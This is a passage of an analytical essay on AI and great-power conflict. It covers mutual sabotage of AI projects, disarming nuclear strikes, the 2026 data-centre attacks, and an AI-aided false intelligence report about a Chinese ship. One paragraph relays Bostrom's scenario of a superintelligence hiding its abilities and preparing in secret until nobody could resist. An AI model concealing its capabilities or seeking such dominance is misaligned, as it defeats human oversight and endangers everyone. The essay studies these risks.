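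States could escalate attacks on a rival's AI project in stages, starting with espionage to learn what the rival is building. Covert sabotage could then make the AI perform worse than its builders expected, perhaps without their realising that anyone had interfered. The next stages are open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and then missile strikes, which Hendrycks and his co-authors think would probably be unnecessary. After that, states could threaten targets unrelated to AI, and escalation could continue through the familiar stages up to nuclear war. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010 without starting a war, is the obvious precedent for the less severe attacks.

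Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the world, since AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. They also think governments should strengthen it, and they propose several ways to keep it stable. Rivals should explain their escalation ladders to each other, so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a general war. They should have cyberattacks good enough to make missiles unnecessary, and they should build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill few people. They also need a way to tell a bid for dominance from ordinary commercial AI, perhaps through inspections.

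Some of this advice goes against normal security practice. IAPS points out that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should not want American projects to have the very best cybersecurity. China could then see what the projects were doing and disrupt them with cyberattacks, so it would have less need for missiles. As a Cold War precedent, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences, which left each of them open to retaliation. Unlike weak missile defences, however, weak security at an AI company could also let a rival or a criminal copy the AI.

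### Red lines that nobody can see

Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* summarises an early critique of MAIM that he published with fellow RAND researchers Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. Nuclear deterrence concerns an act that is hard to miss, whereas a state enforcing MAIM would have to respond to a research project approaching some level of ability, and the critics see no obvious level at which to attack. They also doubt that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

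Advances in software make AI projects harder to monitor and target. If researchers find a way to train the same model with half the computing power, they have in effect doubled the size of their data centre, but satellite images would show no change. A government that watched only buildings and chip shipments could miss the breakthrough, or attack a site that was running customer-service software.

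The most plausible red line is the point where AI systems begin to improve AI systems with little human help. Even that shift is gradual, because a company can automate its research one task at a time. IAPS notes that the leading state could also expand its computing in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. A treaty could set agreed limits, but strikes to enforce it would be a different case, because the target would have broken a rule it had accepted.

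Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, later replied to the critics, and IAPS draws partly on their reply in setting out a defence of MAIM. One argument is that vague threats can still deter. NATO members have never specified exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before they shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew they would never shoot. Another argument is that an attacker can reveal its red lines as it escalates. It would probably begin with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate before anything worse happened.

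The comparison with jets is only partly convincing, because both sides can follow a jet on radar and will roughly agree about where it was, but they may have no shared facts about a training run. Starting low on the ladder is also difficult, because sabotage has to be noticed to communicate anything, but it invites retaliation if everybody notices it. An attacker could privately admit to a covert operation, though it would then lose the protection of secrecy.

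Whether MAIM would work also depends on the speed of AI progress. IAPS thinks China would probably have time to notice and respond if the intelligence explosion took months to years. A sudden leap might catch China unprepared, while slow progress might never give the United States a decisive lead, in which case China would have little reason to attack. MAIM therefore has the best chance of working at speeds between these extremes, and nobody knows whether progress will stay in that range.

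### Could sabotage stop a project?

Mazarr and his colleagues also question whether the threat is credible. They argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A state under attack might move its work underground or spread training across many places.

Spreading a project across several sites could make it much harder to stop. Suppose that an attack has an 80 percent chance of disabling any given site, and that any surviving site could carry on the whole project. To stop the project, the attack has to disable every site. The chance of that is 80 percent with one site, 41 percent (0.8⁴) with four and 11 percent with ten. These figures overstate the protection. A project that lost nine of its ten sites would have far less computing power, so the attack would slow it down even if it didn't end it. The calculation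 also assumes that the attack's success at one site doesn't affect its chance at another, whereas a cyberattack might exploit a weakness that all the sites shared.

Defenders of MAIM reply that computing is still concentrated in fairly few places, and that hardening them would be slow and expensive. According to IAPS, that delay might give China a chance to catch up. China might also corrupt an American model during training, or merely claim to have done so. The American government might then be afraid to trust the model with military tasks, which would make a decisive advantage much harder to get.

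In most of these cases sabotage would delay a project without ending it. A delay helps if the two governments use it to negotiate, but much less if the victim rebuilds in a hardened site and is now convinced that the attacker is an enemy. If China sabotaged American projects while speeding up its own, the United States would have strong reason to escalate. But IAPS expects that a China worried enough to attack would probably also accept limits on itself in exchange for an American slowdown.

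### The incentive to strike early

Mazarr also argues that a state could probably block any attack once it reached superintelligence, so a rival that waited for better evidence might lose its chance to act.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a rival's project will lead to lasting domination, which it counts as a loss of 1. An attack has a 50 percent chance of stopping the project and will bring retaliation, which the government counts as a loss of 0.1. Attacking today is worth 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.15. If the government waits six months, it will learn whether the project is dangerous and can avoid attacking a harmless one. If an attack would still have a 50 percent chance of success, waiting is worth 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.2, so the government waits.

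Now suppose the rival is moving its computers underground, so in six months an attack would have only a 20 percent chance of success. Waiting is worth 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.05, so the government does better to attack today, even though it thinks there is an even chance that the project is harmless. Hardening a site can therefore make an attack more likely while the work is under way, even if it makes one less likely afterward.

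If heavier retaliation meant a loss of 0.3, attacking today would be worth 0.25 − 0.3 = −0.05, and the government would hold back. But retaliation deters a government only if the government expects it, and covert methods appeal to attackers partly because they hope to escape it. The RAND critics think that two states watching each other in this way would drift into "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

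### How likely would such attacks be?

Writing for IAPS, Oscar Delaney estimates the probability of each step in this argument for the case in which the United States leads. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it will attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months. If it does, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three happen.

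Delaney describes this 25 percent as the chance that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months. But by his own definition, the first two steps already produce that delay, and together they have a 42 percent chance. The 25 percent is better understood as the chance that the delay occurs and the United States also gives up trying to build superintelligence alone. The chance that China's attacks do real damage and the United States refuses to back down is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 17 percent. In that scenario, the United States might carry on in hardened data centres. Most of the danger of a wider war lies in this scenario because the United States might also retaliate.

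All three inputs are one researcher's judgements, and Delaney gives reasons for doubting each. China might trust its nuclear weapons to protect it, since even an early superintelligence would struggle to find and disable all of them. Missile strikes on civilian AI projects would be far outside present norms, although cyberattacks are already common. American leaders might see backing down as weakness, or might think China is bluffing, since many of its past "final warnings" had little consequence. But the American public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and a president could present a slowdown as a safety decision.

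Data centres are also part of the wider economy and of military power, so the victim might consider an attack far more serious than the attacker intended. Delaney adds that Russia could have a stronger motive for sabotage than China, because Russia has little hope of competing in AI. A MAIM arrangement that held between Washington and Beijing could still fail because of a third state.

According to IAPS, whether it would be good for MAIM to work depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much extra time would help researchers make AI safe, and how one values a future shared with China compared with one dominated by the United States. Someone who thinks safe superintelligence is nearly impossible without a long pause might accept a lot of sabotage to get that pause.

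### Iran's strikes on Amazon data centres

In March 2026 data centres came under deliberate attack in an ordinary war. The United States and Israel had begun bombing Iran at the end of February. Three days later, Iran's Revolutionary Guard sent explosive drones against Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, according to the American news outlet The Intercept (2026), which calls this the first deliberate attack on private data centres in military history. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) counts two sites hit in the Emirates and one damaged in Bahrain. Brookings, an American think tank, also counts three sites but dates the strikes to 1 March. Amazon confirmed structural damage, loss of power, and water damage from its own fire-suppression systems.

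The Revolutionary Guard claimed that the data centres supported its enemy's military and intelligence work, according to Georgia Tech. The law and security journal Just Security found no public reports that the United States had used data centres in the Gulf to store data or run AI for the war. American rules normally require such data to stay in the United States or on military premises.

*Clouds of war*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), explains that a data centre with both civilian and military uses can be a lawful target in wartime if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An AI still in training would be a doubtful case, because most of its military value would lie in the future.

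The strikes show that drones can damage a data centre and that commercial ownership doesn't protect it from attack. Brookings notes that data centres are expensive to conceal and often physically vulnerable. The strikes also show how quickly one side may retaliate in kind. According to Moffet and Travers, American and Israeli forces responded on 5 March by bombing at least two data centres in Tehran. The Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, expects the largest data-centre campuses to become high-value targets in future wars. It also expects the spread of new campuses to affect defence planning, especially in the Indo-Pacific.

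The strikes are much weaker evidence about attacks between nuclear powers. Iran had no nuclear weapons and was already under heavy bombardment, so it was not deciding whether to start a war. It hit sites in neighbouring countries, not on a great power's territory. The sites provided ordinary cloud services, and Iran was not trying to delay anyone's work on superintelligence. A Chinese leader considering a peacetime strike on a data centre in Texas would face a very different decision. The Iranian case is closer to a situation IAPS mentions, in which the United States and China are already fighting over Taiwan and an attack on AI infrastructure no longer seems outlandish.

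### What the CNAS report proposed

Most writing on MAIM is about a possible Chinese attack on an American project. *Superpowers and AGI*, published on 27 August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also considers an American attack on a Chinese one. Its author, Jacob Stokes, worked on national security under President Obama.

Stokes assumes for the sake of analysis that AGI is imminent or already exists, without judging whether or when it will arrive. He finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for the Chinese government but does not guide AI work in China as it does in Silicon Valley, and may never do so. He also doubts that AGI alone would bring dominance, because a state would have to turn it into wealth, military strength or influence at a reasonable cost, and might sometimes fail.

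The report divides the future into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, one has it and the other doesn't, and both have it. Stokes warns that these phases could blur together if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight, the same difficulty that the RAND critics find in MAIM. Two of his nine recommendations bear directly on sabotage and theft, and none calls for bombing. He recommends that the United States run a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and that it prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first. He also wants better ways to track progress towards AGI and diplomatic channels for discussing it with allies and China.

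The report discusses bombing as an option. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a passage on how a "laggard state" could try to sabotage the leader's AGI through infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes thought cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes him describing missile and bomb attacks as the final option, which "would be the most dangerous and carry the most escalation risk".

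At an online event on 3 September, Stokes urged the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other parts of the government to think through when the United States might try to disrupt Chinese work on AGI, according to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*. He also wanted them to begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify doing so.

The headlines made this sound more like a plan than it was. TechRadar presented the option Stokes called the most dangerous as an instruction to bomb. Both Wilkins and TechRadar wrote that Stokes treats AGI as inevitable, which his summary contradicts. TechRadar also wrote that Iran's strikes had knocked American warfighting capabilities offline, although Just Security had found no public evidence that the US military was using data centres in the Gulf. The alarm still had some basis, because Stokes wanted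 the government to start preparing for a decision that could lead to war between nuclear powers.

The Chinese press reacted within a day of the event. A commentary in the state-run newspaper Global Times said that talk of using force against civilian infrastructure was indistinguishable from terrorism. It warned that the global digital order would collapse if governments could label any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a strategic threat. It also accused Stokes of floating a "preemptive strike", though an attack on a project that might become dangerous years later would be preventive. *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), on the news site Guancha, relayed the charge that the report used a hypothetical technology to justify attacking Chinese civilian infrastructure. Its headline described the idea as "reckless in the extreme", a phrase that appears to come from an American critic,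 the arms analyst William Hartung.

Global Times stressed how close CNAS is to official Washington and suggested that its ideas could later become policy, though neither article is a statement by the Chinese government. MAIM requires each side to understand what the other would do and why, and here a Chinese newspaper read a think tank's proposal for an exercise as a sign of official intentions.

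### Restraint, resilience and riding out the transition

Mazarr argues that MAIM rests on a misunderstanding of Cold War deterrence, which worked because each side could retaliate after any attack, so neither could gain by striking first. Under MAIM, states would routinely prepare to strike first. His *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium" in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also watch the other's progress closely and invest enough in AI to avoid falling far behind. Above all, they would protect their societies and data centres, so that an attack would achieve little and the attacker could expect retaliation.

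He can rely on restraint because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, unevenly across fields. New scientific ideas would still need testing, and factories would still need time to make new products. There would then be no single moment when one state could win total victory or another had a reason to attack. He worries more about a series of smaller dangers, such as a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen or an AI system causing unintended harm. Bombing a rival's data centres would do little about those.

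If Mazarr is wrong about the pace, the promises become much weaker. A government that saw a rival's AI improving itself week by week would be under great pressure to break its word, and the rival would know it. Mazarr admits that there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem, and that leaders might act on a belief in sudden change even if it was false. In that case, he relies on resilience to absorb the shock.

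Frelinger and Mueller, two RAND researchers, build their AGI Rideout strategy on a similar idea. In nuclear planning, to ride out an attack means to absorb it and still be able to respond, so that leaders don't have to fire at the first warning. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to be able to do something similar with AI. They want to prevent a strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and to leave later leaders as many options as possible. They don't intend Rideout as a way to win the race to AGI or to slow it down.

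The strategy reduces the incentive to attack in two ways. First, a rival gains less from striking a more resilient AI industry. In the example with retaliation at 0.1, if the project had been protected well enough from the start to give an attack only a 15 percent chance of success, attacking today would be worth 0.5 × 0.15 − 0.1 = −0.025. Second, defences against AI-enabled weapons reduce what a country would lose if a rival's project succeeded, so it has less reason to attack that project. If they cut the loss from 1 to 0.4, even an attack with a 50 percent chance of success would be worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0. With such defences, the United States would also have less reason to carry out the strikes that Stokes wants it to think through.

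MAIM depends on data centres staying vulnerable, while Rideout involves protecting them. Rideout seems safer, because neither government has to judge when a rival's project has become dangerous. But a rival could be tempted to strike while the protection was being built, so a state that chose Rideout would do better to begin before anyone thought superintelligence was near.

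## Whether advanced AI could undo nuclear deterrence

Fear of nuclear retaliation limits every kind of attack described so far, from sabotage to preventive war. Many scenarios of sudden unification assume that the leader in AI could escape that fear by disarming its nuclear rivals. If that is possible, one government or one AI system might come to dominate the world within a few years. Otherwise, even a state far richer than its nuclear-armed rivals would probably have to leave them independent.

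In his chapter of the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues, "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", Fearon explains why wealth alone isn't enough to undo nuclear deterrence. A state with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon compares wars before the nuclear age to wrestling matches, in which size and strength usually decide the result. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weak state can outbid a strong one when its survival is at stake, because it cares more about the outcome. AI would change this only if it took away the weak state's ability to retaliate.

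### What a disarming strike would require

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, examined this question in Foreign Affairs in 2025 and explained their reasoning in an interview with 80,000 Hours. An attacker could destroy its rival's weapons before launch, disable the command network that orders a launch, or shoot down the missiles in flight. It would probably try all three at once, since each could make up for gaps in the others.

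Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for submarines, and modern ones are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other. AI could combine faint signals from many sensors, such as sonar, magnetic detectors that pick up a steel hull, and satellites that might detect a slight wake on the surface. Underwater drones could then follow the submarine. But the attacker would have to find all the submarines at the same time, because a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

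Russia and China also keep missiles on trucks, which hide in tunnels or under netting and move at night. AI is more clearly useful here, because the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read. In public studies of such attacks, the attacker bombards the whole area where a truck might be with nuclear warheads, so a smaller area takes fewer warheads. A truck that can travel at 40 kilometres an hour might be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where a satellite saw it half an hour ago, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If the sighting is only six minutes old, the area is about 50 square kilometres. But the truck can keep moving while the warheads are in the air, and doubling its speed quadruples the area it could be in.

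Nuclear command networks are hard to destroy physically. The American network consists of more than 150 systems, and some countries' command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. AI would most plausibly help an attacker disable such a network through a cyberattack. Goldstein and Salib, writing for Lawfare in 2025, point out that nobody can hack the American weapons themselves because they are not networked. Their article leaves open whether an AI could attack the systems that transmit launch orders. Fearon expects any such disruption to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications returned. Even destroying the government might not prevent retaliation. British submarines, for example, carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may order the commander to fire if Britain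 no longer exists.

Missile defence has to stop the missiles that survive a first strike. It must track hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound, tell warheads from decoys and hit the warheads, all within about 30 minutes. Winter-Levy mentions a possible American system costing around $3.5 trillion over 20 years, which might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

### How many warheads would get through

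Suppose a first strike leaves the rival with 300 warheads, and the attacker's defence stops each one with probability 0.99, independently of the others. On average, 300 × 0.01 = 3 warheads get through. The chance that none gets through is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. For an even chance of stopping them all, the defence would have to stop each warhead with probability 0.9977. If the first strike left only 30 warheads, a defence that stops each with probability 0.99 would have a 74 percent chance of stopping them all.

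Real failures are not independent. All the interceptors may rely on the same satellites, the same software and the same guess about what enemy decoys look like, so one mistake could let many warheads through. Suppose the defence has a 90 percent chance of stopping everything and a 10 percent chance of a shared fault that lets 30 warheads through. On average, three warheads still get through. The attacker's chance of escaping unharmed rises from 5 to 90 percent, but it also has a one-in-ten chance of losing perhaps 30 cities. If failures were independent, the chance of even ten warheads getting through would be only about one in a thousand.

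Shared faults are also hard to discover in advance. A government could fire at its own mock warheads thousands of times and measure the 0.99 correctly, yet still miss a shared fault that the enemy would be looking for.

Dependence between the parts of an attack can also help the attacker. If destroying the submarines, destroying the trucks, silencing the command network and stopping the remaining missiles each had an independent 90 percent chance of success, all four would succeed 66 percent of the time. But if all four depended on whether one AI system worked as well as its makers hoped, the combined chance could be close to 90 percent. A long list of requirements is therefore weaker evidence that a disarming strike would fail than it first appears, because a single great advance might meet several of them.

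### The case that AI could do it

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects the leader in AI to gain a military advantage that "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents", as he writes in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). He thinks that once AI automates AI research, a leader only months ahead could have vastly superhuman systems while its rivals had roughly human-level ones. It could then use those systems to improve its sensors and targeting. If robots also took over manufacturing, its factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

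That many interceptors would overcome the usual objection that decoys are cheaper than interceptors. If each interceptor missed half the time, independently of the others, twenty fired at the same warhead would all miss only about once in a million attempts. But mass production would help much less if the interceptors shared a fault, because twenty interceptors that all chase the same decoy are no better than one.

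Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* traces the term "decisive strategic advantage" to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which considers a more extreme case. Bostrom thinks a very fast intelligence explosion would probably leave a single project far ahead of all others. A superintelligence could then hide its abilities and prepare in secret until nobody could resist. Its rivals wouldn't develop countermeasures because they wouldn't know they needed any.

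These writers have some historical support. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a hypothetical in which the United States had perfected long-range missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers. American leaders would have been tempted to strike before the Soviet arsenal became more varied, and Soviet leaders to strike before the Americans did. In reality, weapons improved slowly enough for each side to protect its forces. If AI compressed decades of military research into a few years, the slower side might not have time to protect its forces.

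In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a large AI lead could make a first strike workable, so that a great-power war might begin and end within hours. But in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* he sets a demanding standard for a decisive strategic advantage. The attacker must disable all other states' arsenals simultaneously without suffering unacceptable damage in return. A state that disarmed only China would have fewer warheads left and would still face Russia.

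### Why sceptics doubt it

Fearon complains that in debates of this kind, whatever defence one person proposes, another can imagine an AI that defeats it. He therefore looks for things that even a superintelligence could not do. It couldn't predict which plan of attack a general would choose by tossing a coin in a private room, and it couldn't learn from tests that nobody can run. Air traffic controllers can find the faults in their system because they use it every day, but a disarming strike would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right the first time. Fearon also cites Edward Geist, who argues that combining the sensor data for such a strike may be intractable for any computer.

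The rival can make its weapons harder to find and destroy, often without advanced technology, by putting netting over roads, building dummy trucks and playing recordings of submarines underwater. Fearon relays a suggestion that if the oceans became transparent, the United States, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy navies can't follow. Even a perfect missile defence would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. A state could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities in advance, as Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia, or send them by underwater drone.

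Rendall and colleagues are less sure that people can judge whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. They compare such speculation to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair objection to confident claims on either side. Fearon concedes that he would have no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders. His arguments are strongest against AI that is only somewhat better than people and has to act through ordinary machinery. His evidence applies less to more capable AI, but there is also less evidence that such AI is possible.

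In principle, a disarming strike doesn't have to be perfect. Patell and Guest write that a decisive strategic advantage requires reducing the expected harm from retaliation below unacceptably disastrous levels. How much harm is unacceptable depends on the leaders and on what they hope to gain. Patell and Guest report that Coates, in a manuscript still forthcoming in February 2026, concludes that the technical conditions make reducing the harm that far unlikely, even for a state that is the only one with powerful AI.

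*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a simple formula for this choice. Suppose a first strike succeeds with probability π, that failure brings damage *D*, and that the attack itself costs *I*. A government breaks even if the value of winning is

*V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

If *I* is small and an AI system reports a 99 percent chance of complete success, a win needs to be worth only 1/99 of the damage from retaliation to justify a strike. But if a president thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the system is wrong and the strike would fail, the probability of success, π, falls to about 0.79, and winning must be worth more than a quarter of that damage. If retaliation would destroy the country, few victories would be worth that much, though leaders who believed they were about to lose everything might disagree.

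The formula also shows why a strike with a 95 percent chance of destroying every weapon is very different from one that is certain to destroy 95 percent of them. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* gives an example of the second kind. If the rival has 1,000 warheads, 50 survive, and the attacker can be almost sure of terrible losses unless its missile defence is extremely good.

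The paper's own model of a race to AGI contains no such restraint, because it rests on the disputed assumption that the winner will dominate every rival in all domains and that nobody can threaten retaliation.

### Building the hardware and keeping the lead

Pimpale asks how long someone would have to control a superintelligence before gaining a decisive advantage, and what materials they would need. A cyberattack could come soonest, since it needs only computers. Watching the oceans might take millions of sensors, some in waters where the rival could sabotage them. A national missile defence would take years to build, and the rival would see much of the construction.

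Slow construction can also hurt the state that is trying to protect its deterrent. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the first American Columbia-class submarine, whose construction formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. The navy plans to use the class until late in the century. In a thought experiment published by OpenAI, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster by 2030. Ten years at that pace would bring a century of progress, so by 2040 the technology for finding submarines would be about fifty years ahead of what would otherwise be expected at the end of the class's planned service.

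The tenfold speed-up is an assumption, and a country would still have to turn better science into working equipment and deploy it across an ocean. But the example shows that some countries are more exposed than others. Russia and China could respond within months by adding trucks, netting and decoys. Britain, which keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, would have far fewer alternatives.

The leader would also have to stay ahead in AI until it finished building its sensors and interceptors. If that took three years and its rival was one year behind, the rival would spend the last two with AI as good as the leader's had been at the start, and could use it to find and repair weak points in its own forces. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage could make any lead short-lived, since a spy who copied the AI would close the gap at once. IAPS argues, however, that a leader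 could use a large enough lead to interfere with its rivals' AI development, and that automated research might widen a small lead very quickly. The dispute therefore depends less on how capable the leader's AI is than on whether the leader can finish building before its rivals catch up through espionage or engineering.

There may still be dangerous periods before one side adapts to the other's advances. According to Winter-Levy, the American navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s, because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. But the United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal at once, and later Soviet submarines were quieter. Fast AI progress could give one side a larger advantage and leave the other less time to catch up.

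### What fear alone could do

Leaders have to act on their beliefs about their weapons, which could be wrong. Fearon thinks a planned first strike outside a crisis is unlikely, partly because no government could be confident that it would work. He worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack.

Suppose state A expects a loss of 100 if its rival B attacks first, and a loss of 95 if A attacks first, because B's surviving weapons would still destroy most of A's cities. If nobody attacks, A loses nothing. A gains by attacking only if it thinks B is more than 95 percent likely to attack. Now suppose AI improves A's first strike, though not enough to disarm B, and A's expected loss from attacking falls to 40. A then gains by attacking if it thinks B is more than 40 percent likely to attack. B can work this out too, and if it prepares to fire quickly,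 A has more reason to expect an attack. A's leaders would have the same reason to attack if they wrongly believed that AI had cut their expected loss to 40.

B would gain little from starting a nuclear war with a stronger enemy, but it fears losing its weapons before it can use them. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) warns that a state that doubts it could retaliate may diversify its arsenal or adopt launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an attack, before the first warhead lands. Launch on warning can restore deterrence, because an attacker can no longer expect to destroy the missiles on the ground. But it gives leaders only a few minutes to decide and makes them rely on sensors. Frightened states may also hand more of the decision to machines. Horowitz (2026) judges that nuclear states are less likely to use AI in dangerous ways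 when they are confident that they could retaliate.

Russia has already reacted to a threat that was mostly in the future. In 2002 the United States withdrew from the treaty that limited missile defences, although it had no system that could stop a large Russian attack. Fearon notes that concern about American defences appears to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that avoids missile defences by travelling long distances underwater. If a modest defence programme could lead to a new kind of weapon, a widely publicised breakthrough in AI could provoke at least as strong a reaction.

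It would also be hard to show that such fears were exaggerated. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, an article from the Modern War Institute, notes that American and British weather aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 by collecting radioactive dust. Some senior American officials still refused to believe that the American nuclear monopoly had ended. Physical sampling of this kind is unlikely to reveal what a rival's AI can do. A government that hasn't found a way to track submarines can't easily prove that it hasn't, and it may not want to, because rivals who believe in its superiority might make concessions.

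Arms control could calm some of these fears, but there is less of it than before. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* criticises the Trump administration for failing to engage constructively with either Russia or China on nuclear weapons since then. China's arsenal is also growing, and the Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* expects that the United States will have to plan to deter two major nuclear rivals at once. Extra warheads make a disarming strike harder, so some of this growth may protect deterrence. But a state that builds them to protect itself from the United States may also alarm Russia or India.

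## War by misjudgement, machine error and speed

Preventive wars, sabotage and disarming strikes all begin when a government decides to attack. Two governments can also end up fighting when neither wants to, because one believes something false or acts before anyone has had time to check. AI could make such errors more common, and it contributed to one at sea in 2026.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

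In spring 2026, while the United States was at war with Iran, an intelligence report that circulated in the American military falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

An analyst at Special Operations Command had entered information about the ship's cargo manifest into an AI chatbot. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, a detailed summary of CNN's account, the chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese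 ship*, military decision-makers usually treat documents in that format as reliable. The second step may therefore have made the chatbot's mistake look like an established finding.

All four of CNN's anonymous sources said the military moved to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the intelligence, discovered how the analyst had produced it and called the operation off. The press accounts don't identify these officials. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government tool.

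Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, where the underlying intelligence came from, answered CNN's requests for comment. Senior Democratic senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons then asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to let inspectors general investigate. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released doesn't independently establish what happened, so the public case still rests on CNN's sources.

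One of those sources said the report "almost started a war". The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) says more cautiously that the military "came close to boarding" the vessel. The evidence supports this description much better. A war would also have required China to respond with force and both governments to keep escalating. As Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* notes, it isn't possible to tell from the public evidence whether even a clash would have followed.

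Earlier incidents suggest that the boarding probably would not have led to war. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship was stuck at sea for weeks, and when inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia they found none of the chemicals. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens, which the American government blamed on a targeting error. China protested furiously both times but did not use force. China is far stronger today, and an armed boarding in the middle of a regional war might have gone worse. If, for illustration, the boarding had a 10 percent chance of leading to shots between American and Chinese forces, and the shots had a 10 percent chance of leading to war, the risk of war was 1 percent. That is a terrible risk to run over a misread cargo list,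 though "almost a war" overstates it.

The *Yinhe* incident also shows that intelligence agencies could make this kind of mistake without a chatbot. Future risk depends on whether AI makes such mistakes more frequent or harder to catch.

### Overconfident analysis

One of CNN's sources said similar errors had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence community, according to *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* in The Indian Express. Officials also told CNN that AI puts pressure on analysts to produce reports faster, and that no single set of guidelines governs its use. In January 2026 the Pentagon had announced a plan to give advanced AI tools to about three million military and civilian personnel.

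Writing more reports can increase the number of dangerous mistakes, even if each report becomes more accurate. Suppose analysts write 1,000 alarming reports a year, 1 percent of them are badly wrong, and reviewers catch 95 percent of the bad ones. On average, one bad report then gets through every two years. If AI lets the analysts write five times as many reports with half the error rate, but the busier reviewers catch only 90 percent, an average of 2.5 bad reports get through every year (5,000 × 0.005 × 0.1).

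Human review may also be less independent than it looks. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which 50 professional analysts used an AI agent to evaluate a programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They made five decisions, each with two defensible options, such as measuring crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. The researchers randomly chose which options the agent would favour and didn't tell the analysts. The analysts followed the agent on almost all the decisions, and about half of those surveyed later rated the recommendation as more their own ideas than the AI's.

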